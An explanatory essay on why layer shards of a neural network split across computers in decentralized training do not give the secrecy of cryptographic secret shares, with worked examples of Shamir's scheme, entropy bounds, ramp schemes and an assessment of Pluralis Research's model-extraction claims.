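# Why a neural network layer shard differs from a cryptographic secret share

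## What is a layer shard, and why is it compared to a secret share?

A layer shard is a block of consecutive layers from a neural network, including the numbers the network has learned for those layers, stored on one computer while other computers hold the rest. A secret share is one of the pieces that a secret-sharing scheme, a cryptographic method, produces from a password, a key or other data. Both arrangements divide something valuable among several holders so that no holder has all of it. The resemblance matters because some developers now train large language models on strangers' computers and hope that splitting the model will stop those strangers from stealing a copy.

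### A network with four layers

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful. Anyone who has the weights and knows the network's layout can run it, so stealing a model mostly means copying its weights.

The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. The network below has four layers and fourteen weights (counting the multipliers of 1 that the formulas omit). After each of the first three layers, a fixed rule replaces any negative result with zero. Without such a rule, the four layers could be replaced by a single multiplication.

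| Layer | What it computes from the two numbers a and b that reach it | Result for the input 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b, and 2a − b | 4, 5 |
| 2 | a − b, and 0.5a + 0.2b | 0, 3 (the 0 was −1 before the rule) |
| 3 | a + 2b, and 4a + b | 6, 3 |
| 4 | 0.5a + b | 6 |

The intermediate results in the right-hand column are activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights change only in training. In a split model, the activations that matter are the ones sent from one computer to the next.

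Layers 1 and 2 can run on computer A, and layers 3 and 4 on computer B. Each computer is a node, each block of layers is a shard, and each position in the chain is a stage. A computes its two layers and sends B the activations 0 and 3. B needs only those activations and its own layers to compute the output, 6.

Suppose the right answer was 5, so the output of 6 is too high by 1. For every weight, training computes a gradient, the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows, and then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. B can do this for its own six weights. It also sends A the gradients for A's two activations, 4.5 and 2. The 2 means that raising the second activation from 3 to 3.1 would raise the output from 6 to 6.2. (With the error measured as half the squared difference, error and output grow at the same rate at this point.) In layer 2, the weight 0.2 multiplied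 a 5 that fed into the second activation, so its gradient is 2 × 5 = 10. With a step size of 0.01, A lowers the weight from 0.2 to 0.1. A doesn't use the 4.5, because the zero rule had set the first activation to zero. A and B have each corrected their own weights without receiving any of the other's.

### Stages, replicas and whole copies

Engineers call this arrangement pipeline parallelism because different inputs can occupy different stages at the same time. They developed it to save memory. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* identifies its major advantage as letting computers with little memory take part without limiting the size of the model. Data centres also use it to save memory. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 processors, combining pipeline parallelism with three other ways of splitting the work, and still had access to the whole model.

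*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run of realistic size for Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion weights in 32 transformer blocks, the repeated units from which such models are built. The researchers split the model into seven stages. The first held six blocks and the table that turns pieces of text into numbers, the five middle stages held four blocks each, and the last held six blocks and the part that predicts the next piece of text. Outside contributors could join only the middle stages. Each newcomer's computer downloaded the weights of one stage, about 900 million of them according to Pluralis Research's *Contributor Join Flow*. For a passage of 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words), the activations at each stage boundary came to about 21 million numbers, which the system compressed a hundredfold before sending.

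In that run, a separate kind of node, called a trainer, carried the activations across every boundary between stages and kept them until the gradients came back. The trainers held no weights, but each handled the full sequence of activations for its own batches.

Several nodes held copies, or replicas, of each stage. A typical middle stage had sixteen, each training on different text. This made the replicas' weights diverge, so every 20 training steps the nodes of a stage averaged 5% of their weights with one another. Weights therefore moved over the internet, but only among nodes that already held the same stage.

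In data parallelism, nodes hold copies of the same weights and train them on different text. Pluralis-8B used it inside each stage. In its plain form, every node holds the entire model, so a participant has no need to steal it. Most training over the internet has worked this way. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) places DiLoCo and Photon, two established methods for slow connections, in this class and notes that each node trains a full model locally.

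### The claim, and three public runs

Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, wants to turn the memory-saving technique into a business model. Its founder, Alexander Long, set out the plan in two essays. Contributors of computing power would own part of the model they helped to train and earn money when others used it. This works only if no contributor can copy the model and run it privately, so *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) rules out plain data parallelism, where a single dishonest participant could copy it.

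The second essay, *A Third Path* (Long, 2025), makes the most striking version of the claim, that once every participant holds only shards, "the full model never 'exists' in any one point". The claim depends heavily on Long's condition that somebody can enforce this property. Other texts from the company word it differently. Pluralis Research's *Overview* says only that no single processor has to hold the full model, which is a point about memory. Avraham and colleagues go further, writing that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". That does not follow from the point about processors, because one party can run many of them.

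The 2024 essay had set a more demanding requirement than either: no group of participants should be able to obtain the complete weights without using more computing power than training the model would take. Similarly, a model is unextractable if its participants cannot obtain a working copy with far less computing power than training it would take.

Sharding alone does not deliver this. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), who are researchers at the company, write in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that earlier systems which split models across volunteers' computers have no mechanism to prevent extraction. They propose morphing, which multiplies the weights on one side of a stage boundary by a random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse, so that the model's output does not change. They tested it in simulations on a single machine.

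Pluralis has trained three models in public. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists them with their dates and the amount of text used to train each one.

| Run | Date | Tokens | Sign of morphing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion | None in the description |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 531.8 billion (500 billion in the technical report) | None, and the measurements speak against it |
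| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion | None in a very short description |

All three appear to have used plain sharding. The evidence is best for the 8B run. Avraham and colleagues mention morphing only as an extension of their system and don't include it in their detailed list of settings. They also compared snapshots of the same weights taken 500 steps apart and found that the weights had changed about as little as the replicas of a stage differed from one another. Applying a random matrix between snapshots would have changed nearly every number. The choice of optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes, is further evidence. The run used AdamW, which keeps a running average of squared gradients, while Long and colleagues worked out morphed training for optimizers that don't.

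*Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, describes each component of the system used for the 7.5B run, and morphing is not among them. Nodes joining the run copied the weights of their layers from a node that already had them. It is harder to tell whether the 13B run used morphing. Pluralis describes that run in one sentence, as a test of a new coordination service and of direct routing between nodes in place of the trainers. The omission of morphing from so short a description proves little, although a company whose business plan depends on morphing would probably have announced its first public use. Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture*, a longer account of the current system, does not describe morphing either.

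Another problem with "no single party" is that Pluralis had every weight of the 8B model, so the claim is true, at most, of the outside contributors. For the first 5,000 of the run's 60,000 steps, Pluralis owned every node that held weights, eight in each stage. It then opened the middle stages to the public but kept four of its own nodes in each, and it ran the first and last stages alone. Its nodes saved checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage every 500 steps. These were separate files, but joining them is routine. Snewin had written of the earlier run that the team would like to move checkpoints into ordinary centralized software for evaluation and further training. Pluralis did not hide any of this, and Avraham and colleagues state outright that the run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes.

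### What the comparison leaves open

Layer shards invite comparison with secret shares because both are spread among many holders, none of whom has the whole. Long's first essay encourages the comparison by calling for cryptography and AI to converge. Pluralis does not say that its shards are secret shares, however, and Long and colleagues mention secret sharing among the cryptographic remedies they consider too resource-intensive. In Shamir's scheme, the best-known form of secret sharing, a fixed number of shares, called the threshold, recovers the secret, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. Readers who hear that nobody holds the whole model may assume that layer shards have the same property.

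The security of a split model depends on what the holder of some pieces knows, or can work out, about the rest, not on whether anyone holds the whole. If two people each hold half of a torn letter, neither has the whole letter, but each can read half of it. Similarly, computer B in the small network above knows six of the fourteen weights exactly.

Answers to that question come with three quite different kinds of backing.

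An information-theoretic guarantee is a proof that an attacker learns nothing, however much computing power it has. Suppose a friend has a yes-or-no secret and tosses a fair coin where you cannot see it. Your friend tells you the truth if the coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. If you hear "yes", the secret is exactly as likely to be "yes" as it was before. A faster computer would not help you, because the answer contains no information about the secret.

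With a computational guarantee, the information is present, but extracting it provably requires solving a problem believed to be infeasible. The encrypted connection to a bank's website relies on this kind of guarantee. The bank publishes a public key that mathematically determines its private key, so an eavesdropper with unlimited time could calculate the private key. The customer relies on the belief that nobody can do so in a useful amount of time, and the guarantee fails if somebody finds a much faster method.

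An empirical claim rests on the fact that the attacks tried so far failed, or on how much effort they took. If a bicycle lock holds out for five minutes against a tester with bolt cutters, a buyer may reasonably choose it on that basis, but the test doesn't show whether the lock would survive a longer attack or an angle grinder. Long's 2024 condition is that extraction must take more computing than training. Only the second or the third kind of backing could support this condition, because an attacker with unlimited computing could meet any computing requirement.

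## Why do too few secret shares reveal nothing?

Secret sharing has an information-theoretic guarantee because the dealer, the person who splits the secret, mixes it with random numbers that nobody could predict. Any group of holders below the threshold then has only values that would have been just as likely under any other secret. The simplest scheme has two holders and uses one random number.

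### Splitting a number in two

Suppose a dealer uses additive sharing to split a secret s, a whole number from 0 to 16, between Alice and Bob. The dealer draws a number r from the same range, with every value equally likely, and gives it to Alice. Bob gets s − r modulo 17, which means the dealer adds or subtracts 17 until the result lies between 0 and 16. If the secret is 5 and r is 12, then s − r is −7, and Bob's share is 10. Alice and Bob recover the secret by adding their shares modulo 17, which gives 12 + 10 − 17 = 5.

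Alice's share reveals nothing on its own, because the dealer drew it without looking at the secret. Bob's share depends on the secret, but it also reveals nothing on its own. For each possible secret, exactly one value of r would have given Bob a 10. That value is 12 if the secret is 5, 13 if it is 6, and 7 if it is 0. The dealer was equally likely to draw any of these values, so Bob had a 1 in 17 chance of receiving a 10 whatever the secret was. The 10 therefore gives him no reason to favour one secret over another.

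The clock arithmetic is essential. In ordinary arithmetic Bob would have received −7, and since r is never more than 16, he would have known that the secret was at most 9.

The friend with the hidden coin used the same scheme with two values instead of 17. The coin was one share and the spoken answer was the other.

In *On Secret Sharing Systems*, Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983) describe a version for any number of holders. All but one receive independent random numbers, and the last receives a number that combines the secret with all those random numbers. Recovery requires every share, so losing one destroys the secret. They call this danger the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats punch cards, on which people then stored backup keys.

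### Shamir's scheme

In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) lets the dealer set the threshold anywhere from one holder to all of them. The paper opens with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, every group of five needs its own lock that none of its members can open. That takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas in Shamir's scheme each scientist keeps one number.

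The scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves infinitely many lines possible. Three points determine a curve of the form s + ax + bx², and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, a formula whose highest power of x is k − 1.

1. The dealer chooses a prime number p larger than both the secret and n, and does all the arithmetic modulo p.
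2. The dealer draws k − 1 random coefficients, each uniformly from 0 to p − 1, and builds a polynomial with the secret s as its constant term: q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … , ending with the power k − 1.
3. Holder 1 receives q(1), holder 2 receives q(2), and so on. Nobody receives q(0), because that is the secret.
4. To recover the secret, any k holders work out the one polynomial that passes through their points and calculate its value at 0.

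The modulus has to be prime so that division by any nonzero number works. For example, dividing by 3 modulo 17 means multiplying by 6, because 3 × 6 = 18, which equals 1 modulo 17.

If p = 17, the threshold is 3, the secret is 5, and the dealer randomly draws the coefficients 3 and 2, the polynomial is 5 + 3x + 2x².

| Holder | 5 + 3x + 2x² in ordinary arithmetic | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
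| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 15 |
| 4 | 49 | 15 |
| 5 | 70 | 2 |

Some holders have the same number, which does no harm, since each also knows their own position.

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results. These multipliers cancel both unknown coefficients, whatever their values, and leave only the constant term. The sum is 30 − 6 + 15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. Other groups need other multipliers. Holders 1, 4 and 5 use 13, 4 and 1 and get 130 + 60 + 2 = 192, which also leaves a remainder of 5.

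Suppose that only holders 1 and 2 put their shares together. They know that s + a + b = 10 and that s + 2a + 4b = 2, both modulo 17. These two equations have three unknowns, and each of the 17 possible values of the secret s gives exactly one solution for a and b.

| Secret | Only polynomial that fits | Secret | Only polynomial that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x + 8x² | 9 | 9 + 14x + 4x² |
| 1 | 1 + 9x | 10 | 10 + 4x + 13x² |
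| 2 | 2 + 16x + 9x² | 11 | 11 + 11x + 5x² |
| 3 | 3 + 6x + x² | 12 | 12 + x + 14x² |
| 4 | 4 + 13x + 10x² | 13 | 13 + 8x + 6x² |
| 5 | 5 + 3x + 2x² | 14 | 14 + 15x + 15x² |
| 6 | 6 + 10x + 11x² | 15 | 15 + 5x + 7x² |
| 7 | 7 + 3x² | 16 | 16 + 12x + 16x² |
| 8 | 8 + 7x + 12x² | | |

All 17 polynomials equal 10 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. The dealer chose from 17 × 17 = 289 equally likely pairs of coefficients, and for each possible secret, exactly one pair produces these two shares. The same holds for every threshold and prime. *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026) gives the general result that, for every secret, any k − 1 shares are independent, uniformly random values.

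The polynomial for the secret 1 has no x² term. If the dealer had excluded 0 as the x² coefficient to guarantee a quadratic, holders 1 and 2 could have ruled out 1 as the secret.

### What "nothing" means

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), published thirty years before Shamir's scheme, defined exactly what it means for an eavesdropper to learn nothing. The eavesdropper starts with some probability for each possible message. Secrecy is perfect if seeing the encrypted text changes none of these probabilities.

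The definition allows for an attacker who already suspects something. Suppose gossip has made holders 1 and 2 90% sure that the secret is 5. Their shares, 10 and 2, had a probability of 1 in 289 whatever the secret was, so seeing them doesn't favor any value, and the two holders are still 90% sure. Shamir describes the possible values as equally likely after k − 1 shares, which is the special case where the attacker had no suspicion to begin with.

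Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy, usually counted in bits. Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, the sum of each possible value's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A secret that is equally likely to be any of 17 numbers has an entropy of log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. For the holders who are 90% sure that the secret is 5 and think the other 16 values equally likely, the entropy is only about 0.87 bits. A secret that everyone knows has an entropy of zero.

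Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. If S is the secret and V is what the attacker sees, then I(S; V) = H(S) − H(S | V), where H(S | V) is the average entropy S still has for someone who knows V. A random four-digit PIN has about 13.3 bits of entropy. Seeing its first two digits leaves about 6.6 bits, so the mutual information between those digits and the PIN is also about 6.6 bits. The two shares in the example have zero mutual information with the secret, because the secret has 4.09 bits of entropy both before and after the holders see them.

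With these terms the guarantee takes two lines. In the definition used by Williamson (2026), in *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling*, a scheme is perfect if it meets both conditions:

- H(S | shares) = 0 for every group entitled to the secret, so the group can recover it with certainty.
- I(S; shares) = 0 for every other group.

In a threshold scheme, the entitled groups are those with at least k members.

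### Why more computing does not help

Holders 1 and 2 could try every polynomial. With 17 choices for each of three coefficients, there are only 4,913, which an ordinary laptop could check almost instantly. The search would leave the 17 polynomials in the table, one for each secret, and a faster computer would not help the holders choose among them. This is why Karpman (2023), in *A short introduction to secret sharing from linear codes*, can assume an adversary with unbounded computing power and derive security from statistics alone.

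An attacker can still guess the secret, and in the example a guess succeeds one time in 17. The scheme guarantees only that the shares do not improve the guess, so in practice the secret must be large enough to make guessing impractical. A random 128-bit secret has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The dealer can avoid arithmetic with enormous numbers by cutting a long secret into blocks and sharing each block separately. Shamir notes that a 16-bit modulus is enough for up to 64,000 shares.

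The guarantee also covers only the shares, and other information about the secret can undo it. Karnin and colleagues found this problem while looking for a way to detect holders who report false shares. If holder 3 in the example reports 16 instead of 15, the group recovers 6 instead of 5 and doesn't notice the error. They proved that no scheme can detect such tampering when shares are no longer than the secret and only k holders take part.

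To let the holders check the secret they recover, Karnin and colleagues propose putting the secret through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and publishing the result. An attacker can also use that result, by putting candidates through the function until one matches. With 17 candidates this takes almost no time. The 56-bit secret in their example has about 72 quadrillion candidates, which was a serious obstacle in 1983, but an attacker with unlimited computing could test them all and find the secret without any shares. Karnin and colleagues acknowledge that the published check makes the system only computationally secure.

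### Why a share cannot be smaller than the secret

Perfect secrecy requires each share to take up at least as much storage as the secret. Holders 1 and 2, whose shares are 10 and 2, cannot rule out any of the 17 possible secrets, so holder 3's share must determine which is correct. By the recovery formula, the secret is now 30 − 6 plus the third share, which modulo 17 is the third share plus 7. Each secret requires a different third share, so that share must have at least 17 possible values. If it had only 16, two secrets would lead to the same three shares, and the holders could not tell them apart.

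The same reasoning works for every perfect scheme, whether or not it uses polynomials. Let V be any share for which some group A can recover the secret S with V but not without it. In a threshold scheme, any k − 1 of the other holders form such a group. The proof has four steps.

1. Before A obtains V, its members know nothing about the secret, so H(S | A) = H(S).
2. Once they have V, they know the secret with certainty, so H(S | A, V) = 0.
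3. V has therefore supplied them with all the information in the secret: I(S; V | A) = H(S) − 0 = H(S).
4. V cannot supply more information than it has uncertainty of its own, so I(S; V | A) is at most H(V | A). Knowing A's shares can only lower the average uncertainty about V, so H(V | A) is at most H(V).

Together, these steps show that H(V) ≥ H(S). Every share that matters has at least as much entropy as the secret.

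Karnin and colleagues proved this for threshold schemes in a few lines, as the first theorem of their paper. In *Secret Sharing Schemes Based on Min-Entropies* (2014), Iwamoto and Shikata credit them with that case and Capocelli and colleagues with extending the bound to schemes with other rules about which groups may recover the secret. Shannon had found a similar limit for encryption, where perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as much uncertainty as the message.

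Shamir's scheme meets the bound. When all secrets are equally likely, each share is exactly as large as the secret, so five holders together store five times as much data as the secret itself. More complicated rules can require far larger shares. Williamson constructs a set of rules for 30 participants under which at least one participant's share must have at least 5.5 times the entropy of the secret.

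The bound depends on the secret's entropy, which can be smaller than its file size, so a dealer can make the shares smaller by compressing a repetitive document before sharing it. Shrinking them further requires a weaker guarantee. Ramp schemes, for instance, let groups just below the threshold learn part of the secret, and some dispersal methods rely on encryption to protect the pieces.

### What the guarantee needs

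Shamir's proof assumes that the dealer draws every coefficient uniformly at random and draws new ones for each secret. If the dealer instead takes both coefficients from 0 to 3, only two polynomials in the table qualify, and holders 1 and 2 together know that the secret is 5 or 7. Reusing coefficients is even worse. If the dealer later shares the secret 9 with the same coefficients, 3 and 2, holder 1 receives 14 in addition to the earlier 10. The shares differ by 4, as do the secrets, so holder 1 alone learns the difference between the secrets even though the threshold is three.

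The numbers must also come from a finite set, such as 0 to 16, because nobody can draw a number from the whole real line with every value equally likely. *Infinite Secret Sharing* (2013) identifies this as the obstacle to using Shamir's scheme directly on real numbers. It describes a perfect scheme for secrets between 0 and 1 with a threshold of two, in which numbers wrap around at 1 as they do at 17 in the example, but no version for higher thresholds. *Secure PAC Bayesian Regression via Real Shamir Secret Sharing* (2021) uses real numbers anyway because they make the later calculations simpler, although a share may then reveal a little about the secret. Although a neural network's weights look like real numbers, a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits, which a dealer could treat as a whole number and share perfectly.

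The dealer has to know the secret to split it. Iwamoto and Shikata state the usual assumption that the dealer is honest. A dishonest dealer could keep a copy of the secret, or hand out points that do not lie on a single polynomial, so that different groups recover different secrets.

Holders can create shares of a random number, such as a key, without a dealer. Each holder draws a random number, splits it among all the holders using Shamir's scheme, and adds up the shares received from everyone. The sums are shares of the total, which no holder has ever seen. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), the US standards agency's invitation to submit such systems, asks submitters to make clear whether a dealer or a joint procedure creates the shares. A trained model is not a random number, so creating its shares without a dealer would mean training it on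 shares.

Finally, colluding holders must have fewer shares between them than the threshold. One person who has joined three times under three names can recover a secret with a threshold of three. Brandão and Peralta assume by default that all the parties know at the start who the others are, though they allow for systems that establish this later. In a network open to anonymous volunteers, the parties don't know this unless somebody checks identities. An attacker can also accumulate stolen shares over the years, so Shamir recommends replacing the shares from time to time with values of a new polynomial for the same secret.

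The guarantee that k − 1 shares reveal nothing does not cover an attacker who obtains a few bits of every share. If a dealer splits a binary secret by additive sharing, one bit at a time, the last bits of all the shares together reveal the last bit of the secret. *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* studies how well Shamir's scheme withstands such leaks.

The protection ends when enough holders recover the secret. Shamir's paper gives the example of a company whose executives carry magnetic cards, each with one share of the key that signs the company's cheques. Any three cards let a machine rebuild the key, sign a cheque and then destroy the key. While the machine is signing, the whole key is in one place, and anyone who has tampered with the machine can copy it.

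## Does a layer shard meet the definition of a secret share?

No. Below the threshold, secret shares have no mutual information with the secret, whereas a layer shard is a readable part of it. Let θ stand for all the weights of a model and θᵢ for the weights in shard i. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so

I(θ; θᵢ) = H(θᵢ) − H(θᵢ | θ).

The whole model determines each of its shards, so the last term is zero and the mutual information is H(θᵢ), the shard's entire entropy.

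Rebuilding a model with 32 stages takes all 32 shards. For the shards to count as secret shares, any 31 holders together would have to learn nothing about the model, but even a single holder learns part of it.

If each of the small network's fourteen weights were equally likely to be any of 17 values, the whole network would have an entropy of about 57.2 bits. Computer B knows six of the weights, which leaves about 32.7 bits of uncertainty. If B instead held one of two Shamir shares of the network, all 57.2 bits would remain uncertain. B reads the six weights from its own memory, so it needs no attack or special computing power to learn them.

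### The size of a shard

A layer shard is also too small to be a share in a perfect secret-sharing scheme. Pluralis's first public run trained a model with 7.5 billion weights, which take up 15 GB at two bytes each. If 32 nodes held equal shards, each would store about 0.47 GB. In Shamir's scheme, each of the 32 shares would take up 15 GB, for a total of 480 GB. No other perfect scheme could make the shares much smaller, because each share must have at least as much entropy as the secret.

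The word "much" is needed because weights can be compressed a little. The usual two-byte format gives each weight eight bits for its exponent, which sets its rough magnitude, and most weights have similar magnitudes. *ZipServ* (2026) examined three language models and found the exponents had an entropy of less than 3 bits, so a 16-bit weight carried about 10.6 bits of information. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 to 12 bits for a wider range of models. At those rates, the smallest possible share of the 15 GB model would be about 10 or 11 GB. Both estimates come from counting how often each value occurs, so patterns that link different weights could lower them. But a 0.47 GB shard would be large enough only if each weight carried at most half a bit, about a twentieth of the measured amount.

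Sharding is useful because each node needs less memory than the whole model would take, but this saving also rules out perfect secrecy. A node with room for a 15 GB share could hold the whole model.

### Ramp schemes

The size bound depends on the condition that any 31 of the 32 holders together learn nothing. The pieces can be much smaller if the condition is only that no single holder learns anything. Ramp schemes use smaller pieces by setting two thresholds. Groups up to the lower threshold learn nothing, groups that reach the upper threshold recover the secret, and groups in between learn part of it.

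Suppose the secret consists of two numbers, 5 and 9, and the dealer draws one random number, 12. Working modulo 17, the dealer gives 12 to holder 1, 5 + 12 = 0 to holder 2, and 9 + 12 = 4 to holder 3. Each piece is half the size of the secret and reveals nothing on its own, because the 12 could have been any number. Holders 1 and 2 together can subtract their numbers and recover the 5. All three can recover both numbers.

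This scheme gives any two holders half the information, and holders 1 and 2 can together recover one part of the secret exactly. *Strongly Secure Ramp Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Iwamoto and Yamamoto, 2006) shows how to prevent this by mixing the parts of the secret before sharing them. If the dealer adds 5 + 9 to holder 2's random number and 2 × 5 + 3 × 9 to holder 3's, the pieces become 12, 9 and 15. Holders 1 and 2 then learn that the secret numbers add up to 14, but not what either number is.

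With 32 holders, a ramp scheme could divide the 15 GB model into pieces of 15/31 GB, or about 0.48 GB, each barely larger than a layer shard. One piece would reveal nothing about the model, two would reveal 1/31 of the information, and 31 would reveal 30/31. Unless the weights were compressible, the pieces could not be as small as layer shards, because 32 pieces of 15/32 GB would total only 15 GB, leaving no room for the dealer's random numbers.

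Blakley and Meadows (1985), in *Security of Ramp Schemes*, give the example of a magazine whose mailing list fills 12 rolls of magnetic tape. Storing the list in six boxes so that any four can recover it takes 72 rolls with a threshold scheme and 24 with their ramp scheme. They compare using the ramp scheme to putting a lock on a glass door, since a competitor who steals three boxes learns something, though probably not enough to be useful.

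Krawczyk (1993), in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, objects that a ramp scheme limits how much information leaks but not how much the leak matters. For example, an attacker with a few pieces may be able to rule out a particular secret. For a model, 1/31 of the information could be a useless combination of weights or a complete layer.

A layer split corresponds to the extreme ramp scheme with a lower threshold of zero, where even the first piece leaks information. Blakley and Meadows write that this extreme has "virtually no cryptographic security". Layer shards are a particularly weak case because each holder's part of the secret is a set of working weights.

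### Dispersal, striping and encrypted pieces

Storage engineers often split files without trying to hide their contents. Michael Rabin's information dispersal method, published in *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989), splits a file into n pieces, any m of which can rebuild it. Each piece is 1/m of the file's size.

Krawczyk outlines a version of dispersal that uses polynomials, as Shamir's scheme does. In the earlier example, Shamir's dealer combined the secret 5 with the random coefficients 3 and 2 to form the polynomial 5 + 3x + 2x². With dispersal, all three numbers are part of the file. The five holders receive the same values as before (10, 2, 15, 15 and 2), and any three can still recover the polynomial. But holder 1 knows that the numbers in the file add up to 10 modulo 17, which rules out 16 of every 17 possible files. The five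 pieces together take up five thirds of the file's size, compared with five times its size under Shamir's scheme.

In *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing*, Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira (2025) define dispersal by one condition, that enough pieces rebuild the file. A layer split meets this condition when the pieces include one from every stage. It most closely resembles plain striping, in which a storage system writes successive chunks of a file to different disks. Rebuilding the file takes every disk, but anyone who has one disk can read the chunk on it.

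Replicating a stage protects against losing it, but it also means that no fixed number of nodes acts as a threshold. In Pluralis-8B, seven nodes were enough to hold the entire model if they came from seven different stages, while sixteen replicas of one middle stage held only that stage.

Krawczyk's own scheme adds secrecy to dispersal at almost no cost in space, by settling for a computational guarantee:

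1. The dealer encrypts the secret with a random key.
2. The dealer disperses the encrypted file, so that any m pieces rebuild it.
3. The dealer splits the key with Shamir's scheme, using the same threshold m.
4. Each holder receives one piece of the encrypted file and one share of the key.

A group of fewer than m holders knows nothing about the key, so even with the whole encrypted file, they would have to break the encryption to read it. Krawczyk proves this by showing that any method that uses m − 1 shares to tell two secrets apart could also be used to tell their encrypted versions apart, because an attacker with only the encrypted file could cut it into pieces, make up the missing key shares at random, and apply the method.

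In Krawczyk's scheme, each share is 1/m of the secret's size plus the size of the key, where m is the number of shares needed to recover the secret. Krawczyk gives the example of a database shared among five servers, any three of which can recover it. The scheme increases total storage by 66%, compared with 400% for ordinary secret sharing. Aureliano and colleagues reduce each share to 1/m of the combined size of the secret and key by using part of the encrypted file in place of the random coefficients that protect the key. For a 1,024-bit secret, a 256-bit key and a threshold of two, a share is 1,024 bits in Shamir's scheme, 768 in Krawczyk's and 640 in theirs.

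The guarantee depends on the encryption. Krawczyk also described a version for holders who might return false shares. *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals* (Bellare and Rogaway, 2006) showed that this version can fail if the encryption meets only the definition in Krawczyk's paper.

For the 15 GB model and 32 holders, a share in Krawczyk's scheme would be 0.47 GB plus 32 bytes for a 256-bit key. This is almost exactly the size of a layer shard, yet any 31 holders together could not feasibly learn anything about the model. So the size of a shard does not rule out a computational guarantee of secrecy. But a node can't run a layer on ordinary encrypted data. To use the model, somebody would have to collect all 32 shares and decrypt the whole model in one place. A layer shard is useful to the network because its weights are not hidden, which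 lets its holder compute with them.

### No added randomness, and layers that know each other's history

In Shamir's scheme, the dealer's random coefficients are separate from the secret, so someone who knows that the secret is 5 still cannot tell which of 17 values holder 1 received. A model's weights also start out as random numbers, but that randomness becomes part of the secret and does not mask it. Someone who knows the whole model can therefore tell exactly what each node holds.

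A shard may even reveal something about layers its holder does not have. The entropy of the whole model is

H(θ) = H(θᵢ) + H(rest | θᵢ),

where "rest" means all the other weights. If the layers were independent, the last term would simply be H(rest). Training makes them dependent. In the small network, computer A lowered a weight from 0.2 to 0.1 using a gradient that B had calculated with its own weights. Different weights in B would have led to a different change in A.

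In very simple networks the connection can be exact. Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, u and v, and multiplies its input by both. During training, u changes in proportion to v, and v changes in proportion to u, with the same factor. If the training steps are infinitely small, u² and v² therefore always change by the same amount, so u² − v² stays constant. If u starts at 4 and v at 1, this difference is 15. Anyone who knows that and later sees that u is 8 can conclude that v is 7 or −7.

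Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, looked for such laws in modern networks, including residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its input. They found laws within blocks, but proved that in convolutional residual networks, a type common in image recognition, no such law links neighbouring layers in different blocks. For a simplified version of the optimizer Adam, they found none except when each layer had a single weight. Pluralis-8B was split into stages at block boundaries and trained with a variant of Adam, so such exact relations probably do not connect its shards.

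Looser connections can still be easy to detect. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (Park, 2026) solves a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which had taken apart a network of 48 residual blocks and shuffled the pieces. Each block contained two weight matrices. Park multiplied every possible pair and compared the sum of the product's diagonal with the product's overall size. The 48 true pairs scored at least 1.76 and the false ones at most 0.58, so Park could match every pair from the weights alone. Joint training can therefore leave a clear mark on two sets of weights, but both matrices in each pair came from the same block, and a stage made of whole blocks would contain both. To recover the exact order of the blocks, Park also used the network's recorded inputs and predictions.

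*All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) gives some evidence about whole stages. It describes a way to continue training after every node in a stage has failed, by replacing the stage with an average of its two neighbours, weighted towards the one with larger gradients. In a test on a language model with 500 million weights, this worked considerably better than using random weights or a copy of the previous stage. The neighbours were therefore useful for replacing the missing stage, although the method didn't recover its weights and doesn't work for the first or last stage. It is hard to tell how much of the success came from information in the neighbours, because language models tolerate missing layers fairly well and the comparison didn't include leaving the stage out.

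None of these experiments measures how many bits of information one stage reveals about another. A layer shard would not meet the definition of a secret share even if that number were zero.

### "Cannot rebuild everything" and "learns nothing"

The holder of one shard lacks the full model, and Long and colleagues want to protect this property. Under plain sharding, this protection lasts only until a participant has left and rejoined often enough to collect every stage.

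Cryptographers have a definition close to this weaker property. *Partial Secret Sharing Schemes* (Jafari and Khazaei, 2020) defines a scheme as partially secure if every group entitled to the secret learns more about it than any group that is not. A layer split meets this definition as long as the other stages do not completely determine the missing one. A scheme that gave unauthorized groups nearly all of the secret would also meet it, which is why Jafari and Khazaei call the notion extremely relaxed.

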